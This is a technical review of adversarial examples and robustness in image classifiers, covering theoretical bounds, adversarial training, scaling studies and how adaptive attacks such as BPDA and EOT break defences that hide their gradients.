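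### Rare errors are never far away

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaces images with a task simple enough to prove a theorem about. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which one. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD still found errors, even though its projection step returned every point to its original sphere, so the correct label could not change. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

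The theorem applies to any classifier. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half but less than 1, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even rare errors lie close to most points. On a unit sphere, a single coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts only 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, above the equator. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises that height only to about 0.21.

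The theorem assumes points spread evenly over a sphere, distances measured in L2 and an error rate above zero. It does not rule out robustness. A simpler network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary when it was trained on unlimited fresh examples. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that set its boundary were wrong. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a way to build a classifier for the spheres that is near-perfect even under attack.

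Networks have more room to move their errors away from the data on real images than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits, which vary mostly along a few directions, would therefore allow errors about five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

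### Smooth fitting needs many parameters

A model may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant L measures smoothness: it is the most that the output can change per unit of L2 distance moved in the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p parameters. They prove that, with high probability, every such model that fits the training data to below the noise level has

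L ≥ C · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors, where C depends on the noise and on how far below it the model fits. With p = n, which is roughly enough to fit the data, √(nd/p) is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. It falls to 1 only when p reaches nd, so a smooth fit needs about d times as many parameters as a fit of any kind.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes to them make only small changes to the model's output.
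- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Smooth functions are therefore almost constant over most of the inputs.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits some of it.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry keeps the function near its average, so the probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can produce roughly e^p distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

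Fitting Nakkiran's noisy labels required a steep function, which illustrates the mechanism. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the problem. This is consistent with Nakkiran's result that a network was robust after one pass through the training data.

A model needs at least the size given by the law to be smooth, but a model that large may still be steep. The law concerns squared error on the training data and L2 smoothness, whereas robust accuracy concerns new images. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and obtained a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded data. They also showed that if the number of examples grows faster than exponentially in d, L must grow however large the model is. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended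 the law to common classification losses.

Bubeck and Sellke used the law to estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called such comparisons "highly speculative", and the estimate depends heavily on the dimension assigned to images, which they took to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite a measured estimate of about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, that would give nd ≈ 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached.

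### The set of inputs a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues turn from the pictures to the network's own categories. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as every possible input to which it gives that label with high confidence:

PM = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

For a CIFAR-10 network, D is 3,072. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

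(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is exactly k. The nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. It gives only a lower bound here, because an accurate estimate would take exponentially many samples.

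| Measure of dimension, CIFAR-10 | Natural pictures of a class | Ordinary network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 | at least about 150 |

The paper's headline comparison, 3,060 dimensions against about 20, mixes the two measures. Most samples from the ordinary network's "cat" set look like noise to a person.

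A set that extends in almost every direction should lie close to almost every input. To put numbers on this, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position. The expected squared L2 distance from a random input is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, because two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. The second covers whatever distance remains in the other directions. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But √50 is about 7, while the longest change within the usual L-infinity budget has an L2 length of 1.74. The ellipsoid shows why dimension should matter, but does not bring the set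 close enough to account for actual attacks.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them for that. Their sets also lay farther from random noise. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the lowest-dimensional sets were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

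Salvatore and colleagues conclude that high dimension is the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. Their test shows a correlation, but three features of the test weaken the case that high dimension is the cause. First, adversarial training, the leading method for making networks robust, could raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension independently. Second, the threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks, which often give correctly classified pictures a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, than for ordinary ones, which often give at least 0.95. Third, every search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough to make a network confident, the samples are still mostly noise and get a high participation ratio, so the measured dimension partly reflects the distance it is supposed to explain. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional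 sets, without showing them perturbed pictures, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

### Would larger models or better data help?

Several of these explanations can be true together. Linearity describes how small input changes add up to a large change in the output, and useful but fragile features would explain why training gives weight to the directions in which those changes add up. A linear classifier also gives the same label to everything on one side of a flat boundary. That region extends in nearly every direction, so near-linearity would produce high-dimensional sets of adversarial examples. Fitting noisy labels can create further adversarial examples, including some that do not transfer to other models.

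The two explanations conflict most clearly over how accuracy relates to robustness. On the spheres, reducing test error is the only way to gain robustness. If fragile features cause the problem, a network can become more accurate by using more of them and remain just as easy to fool. Evidence from images favours the feature explanation on this point. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reach about 95% clean accuracy with no robust accuracy, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training had increased robustness without reducing test error.

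Only the law of robustness implies that a robust model must be large. On the linear account, a larger network built from the same components stays vulnerable unless its training penalises the vulnerability, though *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that a network with enough hidden units can represent a robust function, which a linear model often cannot. Salvatore and colleagues' results for CLIP, a model trained to match a huge collection of pictures with captions, suggest that scale is not enough for robustness under an ordinary training objective. On inputs the size of CIFAR-10's, CLIP's "cat" set had a participation ratio of 2,650. At full resolution, the set for a prompt of random letters had about as high a dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

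The explanations differ more in what they predict about adding data. On the spheres, more examples would help, but slowly, because the distance to the nearest error grows little as errors become rarer. More pictures of the same kind would not remove fragile features, since those features predict the new labels too. Pictures altered so that these features no longer predict the labels would remove them, as the companion experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed. Under the law of robustness, more examples with noisy labels raise the number of parameters needed, but the theorem does not cover labels without noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that more data helps if it shrinks the set of inputs that a network accepts, and they interpret the gains from training on synthetic pictures in that way.

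## How much robustness does adversarial training buy?

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs that an attack recomputes as the model learns. On CIFAR-10, with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, it raises robust accuracy from about zero to somewhere between 50% and 75%, depending on the model, the data and the amount of computation. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, had a clean accuracy of 94.36% and a robust accuracy of 0% after ordinary training, compared with 84.59% and 49.12% after adversarial training.

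### The objective and one training step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already trained networks on one-step attacks in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD instead and wrote the aim as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack from the previous sections. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst picture in each ball and not from the original. In practice, that is the worst picture that PGD finds.

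Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. One training step runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point in its ball.
2. Run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current weights, projecting back into the ball after each.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures and update the weights once.
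4. Throw the perturbations away, since the next batch will face an attack on the new weights.

The attack accounts for most of the computation. The unit here is one forward pass, which computes the network's output for a picture. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one to compute the output and two to work backwards to the gradient for the weights. A PGD step takes about 2, because it needs only the gradient for the input, so ten steps take 20. The recipe also needs the output for the unaltered picture (1 unit) and a final loss that involves both versions of the picture (6 units). The total is 27 units, or nine times the computation of an ordinary step.

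By the same count, a single attack step would bring the total down to 9 units. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes how training with a single step can fail. In catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists the one-step attack, but its robustness to PGD collapses during training. A network can defeat the one-step attack by curving its loss surface so that the step misses the point of highest loss.

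Several remedies exist, such as starting from a random point or penalising gradients that change direction within the ball. You and Lee change the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, with a curvature of at most ½. If z is the list of logits for the original picture and z′ the list for the perturbed one, then

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

Their method minimises the right-hand side, whose last term penalises any movement of the logits, including movement that has not yet raised the loss much. The method made existing one-step training more robust with little extra time.

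### TRADES and its weight

The final loss in Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It starts from the fact that a model can fail on a picture in two ways. It may misread the unaltered picture, or it may read it correctly but change its answer somewhere in the ball. TRADES has one term for each:

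cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9, and the attack lowers it to 0.6. The first term is then 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, a common setting, the second term is 1.13, about ten times the first.

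The second term does not depend on the correct label, so a network that returned the same probabilities for every picture would bring it to zero and still be useless. Raising β moves training in that direction, favouring stable predictions over correct ones.

Raising β can reduce clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.21% at β = 2 to 93.07% at β = 6. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% at β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. Earlier work had found that β = 5 worked best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate this benchmark, so β needs tuning for each architecture.

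### Why robustness may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust accuracy can require far more training examples than clean accuracy does.

Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input x has d coordinates. Coordinate i equals y·θᵢ plus random noise with standard deviation σ, where each θᵢ is unknown and is either +1 or −1. A natural learner averages y·x over n examples and uses the result w as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is θᵢ plus an error of typical size σ/√n.

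These errors do little harm on unaltered inputs, because they are positive as often as negative and largely cancel in the sum w·x. But as the earlier linear calculation showed, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. This is a sum of absolute values, so the errors cannot cancel, and noisy weights let the attacker shift the score further.

With d = 3,072 (the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image), σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, the classifier gets about 98% of unaltered inputs right after training on a single example. But its weights have an average absolute value of about 4, when they should be 1, so the attacker can shift the score by about twice a typical input's distance from the boundary. Robust accuracy is about 1% after that one example, and it rises above 99% after twenty.

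The learner generally needs a number of examples proportional to ε²σ² for robust accuracy. One example is enough for clean accuracy until σ reaches the order of d^(1/4). At that noise level, robust accuracy requires on the order of ε²√d examples, which grows with the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which each coordinate is +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values before classifying undoes the attack, so the extra examples are no longer needed.

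### Why robustness may cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses an example in which more data would not help. One input coordinate is reliable and equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, 95% of the time. The other d coordinates are fragile, and each is y·η plus noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, a single fragile coordinate is almost useless for predicting y, but the sign of the average of all d matches y 99.87% of the time.

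An attacker who may change each coordinate by 2η, or about 0.11, can shift the average of every fragile coordinate from +η to −η or the reverse. The classifier that reached 99.87% accuracy is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate stays at 95%, because a change of 0.11 cannot turn +1 into −1. The learner therefore cannot have both 99.87% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

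A cleverer classifier can't avoid this problem. After the attack, an input whose reliable coordinate is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose reliable coordinate is wrong. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of the data, so it must classify at least four-fifths of these inputs correctly. Each time it does, it misclassifies the attacked input that looks the same. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most one-fifth of 95%, or 19%.

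The fragile coordinates are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust features. Their experiments with relabelled images gave good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains such features. The example shows that giving up these features can reduce accuracy. It doesn't show by how much, because nobody knows what share of the accuracy on real images depends on them.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the trade-off to the network's last layer, which normally takes the dot product of the picture's features with a list of weights for each class. In an ordinarily trained network, Wang replaced this layer with one that measures the Euclidean distance from the features to the centre of each class. The new layer reacts less to changes in the features, whether they come from an attacker or from a real difference between two pictures. It kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10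 under small perturbations that made the standard layer's accuracy collapse, but layers of this kind tend to lose accuracy when there are many classes. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the comparison used Auto-PGD, and accuracy under that attack alone has greatly overstated the robustness of some models.

### Generated pictures and ordinary pictures

The two theories differ on whether more data can close the gap between clean and robust accuracy, a question experiments can address. More data closes it in Schmidt and colleagues' example, but no amount does in the example from Tsipras and colleagues.

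CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers added images generated by diffusion models, which work by removing noise step by step. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with 50 million generated images, varying the proportion of generated to real images. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, which tends to give accuracies about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

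| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| Half | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| Nine-tenths | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| All | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Training on generated images added about 17 points to both clean and robust accuracy. A shortage of data therefore explains much of the apparent loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on the original dataset, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory would suggest. Transformers overfit small datasets more readily than convolutional networks do, so the gain is probably larger here than for a WideResNet. Some of the loss may still be unavoidable.

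*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of more data in ordinary rather than adversarial training. It compared 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The models were tested on six groups of changes, including colour shifts, geometric masks, pasted-in objects and artistic renderings. With ten times more training data, the share of correctly classified pictures that a change could make a model misclassify fell by 3.2 percentage points on average.

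Larger datasets usually go with larger models, however. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the formula for this attack success rate, in percent, was

137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

Ten times more data now added less than half a point, while a model ten times larger added 12.5. This split is rough because the two factors have a correlation of 0.59 and there are only 36 models. The choice of images also seems to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many came close but did not match it.

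The study shows that training on huge collections of ordinary pictures brings only a modest gain, even against changes that nobody optimised against the model. The large gains in the table above came from training on attacked versions of extra pictures. The study does not measure robustness in an L-infinity ball, since its changes had no norm limit and no attack used the model's gradients.

### A scaling law for robustness

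Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more data, larger models and more computation could improve robustness. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on generated versions of CIFAR-10 with 5 million to 100 million pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of differing quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is zero for a perfect match. Each network saw nearly every picture only once, which made it easy to isolate the effect of an additional picture.

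They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures. With N parameters and D training pictures, it can be written as

loss = A/N^a + B·(1 + FID)^s / D^b + E·(1 + FID)^r,

where the remaining letters are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. A better generator lowers the floor: it was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for an imaginary perfect one. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that had played no part in the fit.

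The quality of the generated images affects how best to divide extra computation between network size and dataset size. With the worst generator, the best use of ten times the computation was a network about 5.4 times larger and a dataset 1.9 times larger. With one of the best generators, the factors were 3.6 and 2.7. The fits also implied that the previous record-holder, a network of 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget. To check this, the team trained a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, a point higher than the larger network.

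Their largest network trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and some real ones. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous robust accuracy record. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Beyond that, the formula predicts slow progress towards a ceiling near 90%. Even with an unlimited supply of perfect pictures, a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. By the study's own rule for counting operations, the largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰, so the forecast extrapolates by nearly ten orders of magnitude. It also assumes WideResNets and the training recipe described above. A better architecture or algorithm would have a different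 curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend looking for one. A safer conclusion is that multiplying the computation by ten or a hundred will not make this recipe match people.

### When the attacked picture no longer fits its label

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked pictures no longer have a right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best network, and asked three members of their research team and GPT-4, then a leading AI model, to classify the attacked versions. The people could rate their confidence as high or low, and they classified the unaltered versions afterwards.

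On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked pictures that fooled the network. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

The human error rate of nearly a tenth is an unreliable measure of how many pictures the attack spoiled. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and blurry, and people misread more than a tenth of these difficult ones even without an attack. Some correct answers were also guesses. The researchers therefore counted a picture as valid if two of the four human classifiers gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake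 as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like another class. The rest had become too unclear to recognise.

Perturbations within the 8/255 budget were supposed to leave the true class unchanged, but they changed it for these 727 images. If a network labels a perturbed horse as a deer, the label is marked wrong even though people also see a deer. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network still has much room to improve, but less than the raw figure suggests.

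An attack can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that looks like noise to a person. A robust network ignores such patterns, so an attack usually has to change what the picture shows, which can make the original label wrong. There are signs that the attacks used in training also do this, and a network trained to keep the label "horse" for something that now looks like a deer is learning an error. This could account for part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

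The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it looks. The images came from an attack on one particular network, and attacking a network that reached 90% would produce different images. The attack also wasn't designed to fool people, so human accuracy on worst-case perturbations could be lower.

### The record since 2024

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 analysis of the RobustBench leaderboard, reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6% for the best CIFAR-10 entry under L-infinity perturbations. Amini and colleagues made this entry by adding an operation called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network, with no new adversarial training. For each internal feature, MeanSparse subtracts the average value, sets small deviations to zero and adds the average back. Small deviations contribute little to recognising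 a picture, but an attack relies on many of them.

The gain of 1.57 points may be overstated because, where MeanSparse sets a deviation to zero, the gradient through that feature vanishes, which can weaken gradient-based attacks. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and designed an adaptive attack to address it, but they ran it only on a small ResNet-18, not on the record model.

Nobody else appears to have published an adaptive attack on MeanSparse. Wang tested a MeanSparse model for ImageNet, but with a lighter version of AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that even the full version can miss a great deal, by breaking a defence that had done well under it.

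For models that rely on adversarial training alone, the AutoAttack figures seem reliable. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports testing ten leading CIFAR-10 models, chosen before MeanSparse appeared, with a combination of 17 attacks. For the top two, the combination lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 and 0.14 points compared with AutoAttack. The largest drop was 0.99 points, for a model that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The record of 75.28% is therefore provisional, and only the underlying network's 73.71% is secure.

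Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached about the same level without an added operation that blocks gradients. After 10,000 passes of training, its accuracy was 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean inputs. It does not seem to be on the leaderboard, since its clean accuracy is higher than that of any model VanillaBench lists for this budget. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and no one seems to have reported a figure higher than 75.28% since.

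### What it costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. VanillaBench makes this comparison for 186 robust models. The table gives the average accuracy gaps in percentage points. The gap to the same architecture is averaged over only the 90 models where Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same network after ordinary training.

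| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture | Top model, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.92 | 93.6 / 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 4.04 | 95.51 / 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 13.96 | 75.13 / 44.78 |
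| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 78.80 / 62.12 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models use other architectures and sometimes far more data. The gap to an ordinary model with the same architecture is a fairer measure, and it ranges from 4 to 14 points.

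Bunzel also gives a version that substitutes similar architectures for missing ones, but its CIFAR-100 comparison is unreliable. It compares the top model with a baseline of 95.34%, which is the accuracy VanillaBench lists for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The average gap of 17.47 points in that version is therefore too large.

Across the leaderboard, the most robust models are also among the most accurate. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models for L-infinity trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points in clean accuracy, about half the average gap for all 98. Better data and larger networks have improved both accuracy and robustness, even though adjusting the weight in TRADES improves one at the expense of the other within a single training recipe. Wu and colleagues' transformer narrows the gap further, to 3.74 points. The gap is still large on CIFAR-100, which has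 a hundred classes. Its ten most robust models are 21 points behind the best ordinary one, and the top entry fails on more than half of the test images under attack.

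## Why do defences that stop fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones?

A defence can stop an attack by removing the adversarial examples from the norm ball or by making them hard for that attack to find. A test with a fixed attack gives the same score in both cases. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence, can often work out why the search fails and fix the search. Most of the defences that researchers have broken since 2017 had only made their adversarial examples hard to find.

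### One attack against all attacks

Let a stand for an attack, meaning any procedure that takes a picture and returns a perturbed picture from its norm ball. A fixed test reports the accuracy of a classifier f under that one attack:

accuracy under a = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

A claim of robustness concerns the lowest accuracy that any attack could produce, including attacks that somebody designs after reading about the defence:

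robust accuracy = min over all attacks a of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

Defining robust accuracy as the minimum over all attacks agrees with the earlier definition, which took the minimum over δ separately for each picture, because the best possible attack finds a worst point in every ball. A fixed attack is one of these attacks, so accuracy under it is never lower than robust accuracy. The gap between them is the share of pictures whose balls contain adversarial examples but for which the fixed attack found none.

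Different attacks fail on different images, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend taking the worst result across all attacks for each image and then averaging over images, as AutoAttack does. They recommend this over reporting the accuracy under the single strongest attack.

In a fixed test, the attack is chosen before the defence, so a designer can keep adjusting the defence until the attack fails. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. For example, multiplying the logits by 100 is enough to block PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This can happen without cheating. A designer who tries twenty variants and publishes the one with the best score is selecting both for robustness and for a large gap between measured and actual robustness,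 and a large gap seems much easier to get.

### How a defence hides its adversarial examples

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design leaves an attacker without useful gradients. They found three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerically unstable one.
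- **Stochastic gradients** differ from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a loop that cleans the picture many times. If each of 100 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.8, about two ten-billionths of it remains. If each pass multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 80 million times.

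A small example shows how rounding defeats the usual attack. A linear classifier for pictures of three grey pixels has weights (3, −2, 1) and a constant of −0.1. It answers "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The defence rounds every pixel to one decimal place before classifying, to try to remove small perturbations. It turns the picture (0.42, 0.58, 0.32) into (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), which scores 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, or "cat". The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.08.

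PGD makes no progress because the gradient is (0, 0, 0). Raising the first pixel from 0.42 to 0.421 has no effect, since both values round to 0.4, and the same is true of small changes to the other two pixels. Every step therefore has length zero, and PGD returns the original picture however long it runs, so an evaluator would count the picture as robust.

The standard remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass, which computes the score, but replaces it in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Rounding to one decimal moves a pixel by at most 0.05, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The gradient of the score is now (3, −2, 1). To lower the score, PGD darkens the first and third pixels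 and brightens the second, here in steps of 0.02:

| Step | Picture | After rounding | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.42, 0.58, 0.32) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.30) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.62, 0.28) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.64, 0.26) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| 4 | (0.34, 0.66, 0.24) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) | −0.4 | −0.16 |

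The defended score stays the same for three steps and drops below zero at the fourth, so the classifier answers "dog". The ball therefore contained an adversarial example from the start. The last column shows why the attacker has to keep the rounding in the forward pass. Without it, the attacker would see a negative score at step 3 and stop with a picture that the defended classifier still labels "cat". Athalye and colleagues found that, on real defences, using the substitute in both passes worked many times worse or not at all.

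An attacker can counter a randomised defence by averaging over its randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation to each picture, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all transformations, and the gradient of that loss is the average of the individual gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates this average from a sample of transformations at every step of the attack. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 but varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time, whereas the mean of 100 draws gives it about 98% of the time.

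Adaptive attacks take more computation, and some designers assumed that no attacker would use that much. One defence randomly resizes and pads the picture. Its designers tested it with an attack on a few fixed patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran expectation over transformation (EOT) over the whole range of patterns, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

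Reparameterisation is a third remedy, for long loops. If g is the cleaning loop, the attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z. The gradient no longer has to pass through the loop. BPDA can also work on long loops. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each picture, and its designers had ruled out attacking the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA cut its reported accuracy from 46% to 9%.

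### The record from 2017 to 2020

The first large re-examination concerned detectors, which try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked ten of them. One detector was a small network that read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack aimed only at the classifier, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. An attack on the classifier and detector together defeated it completely, while raising the average L2 change only from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small to see.

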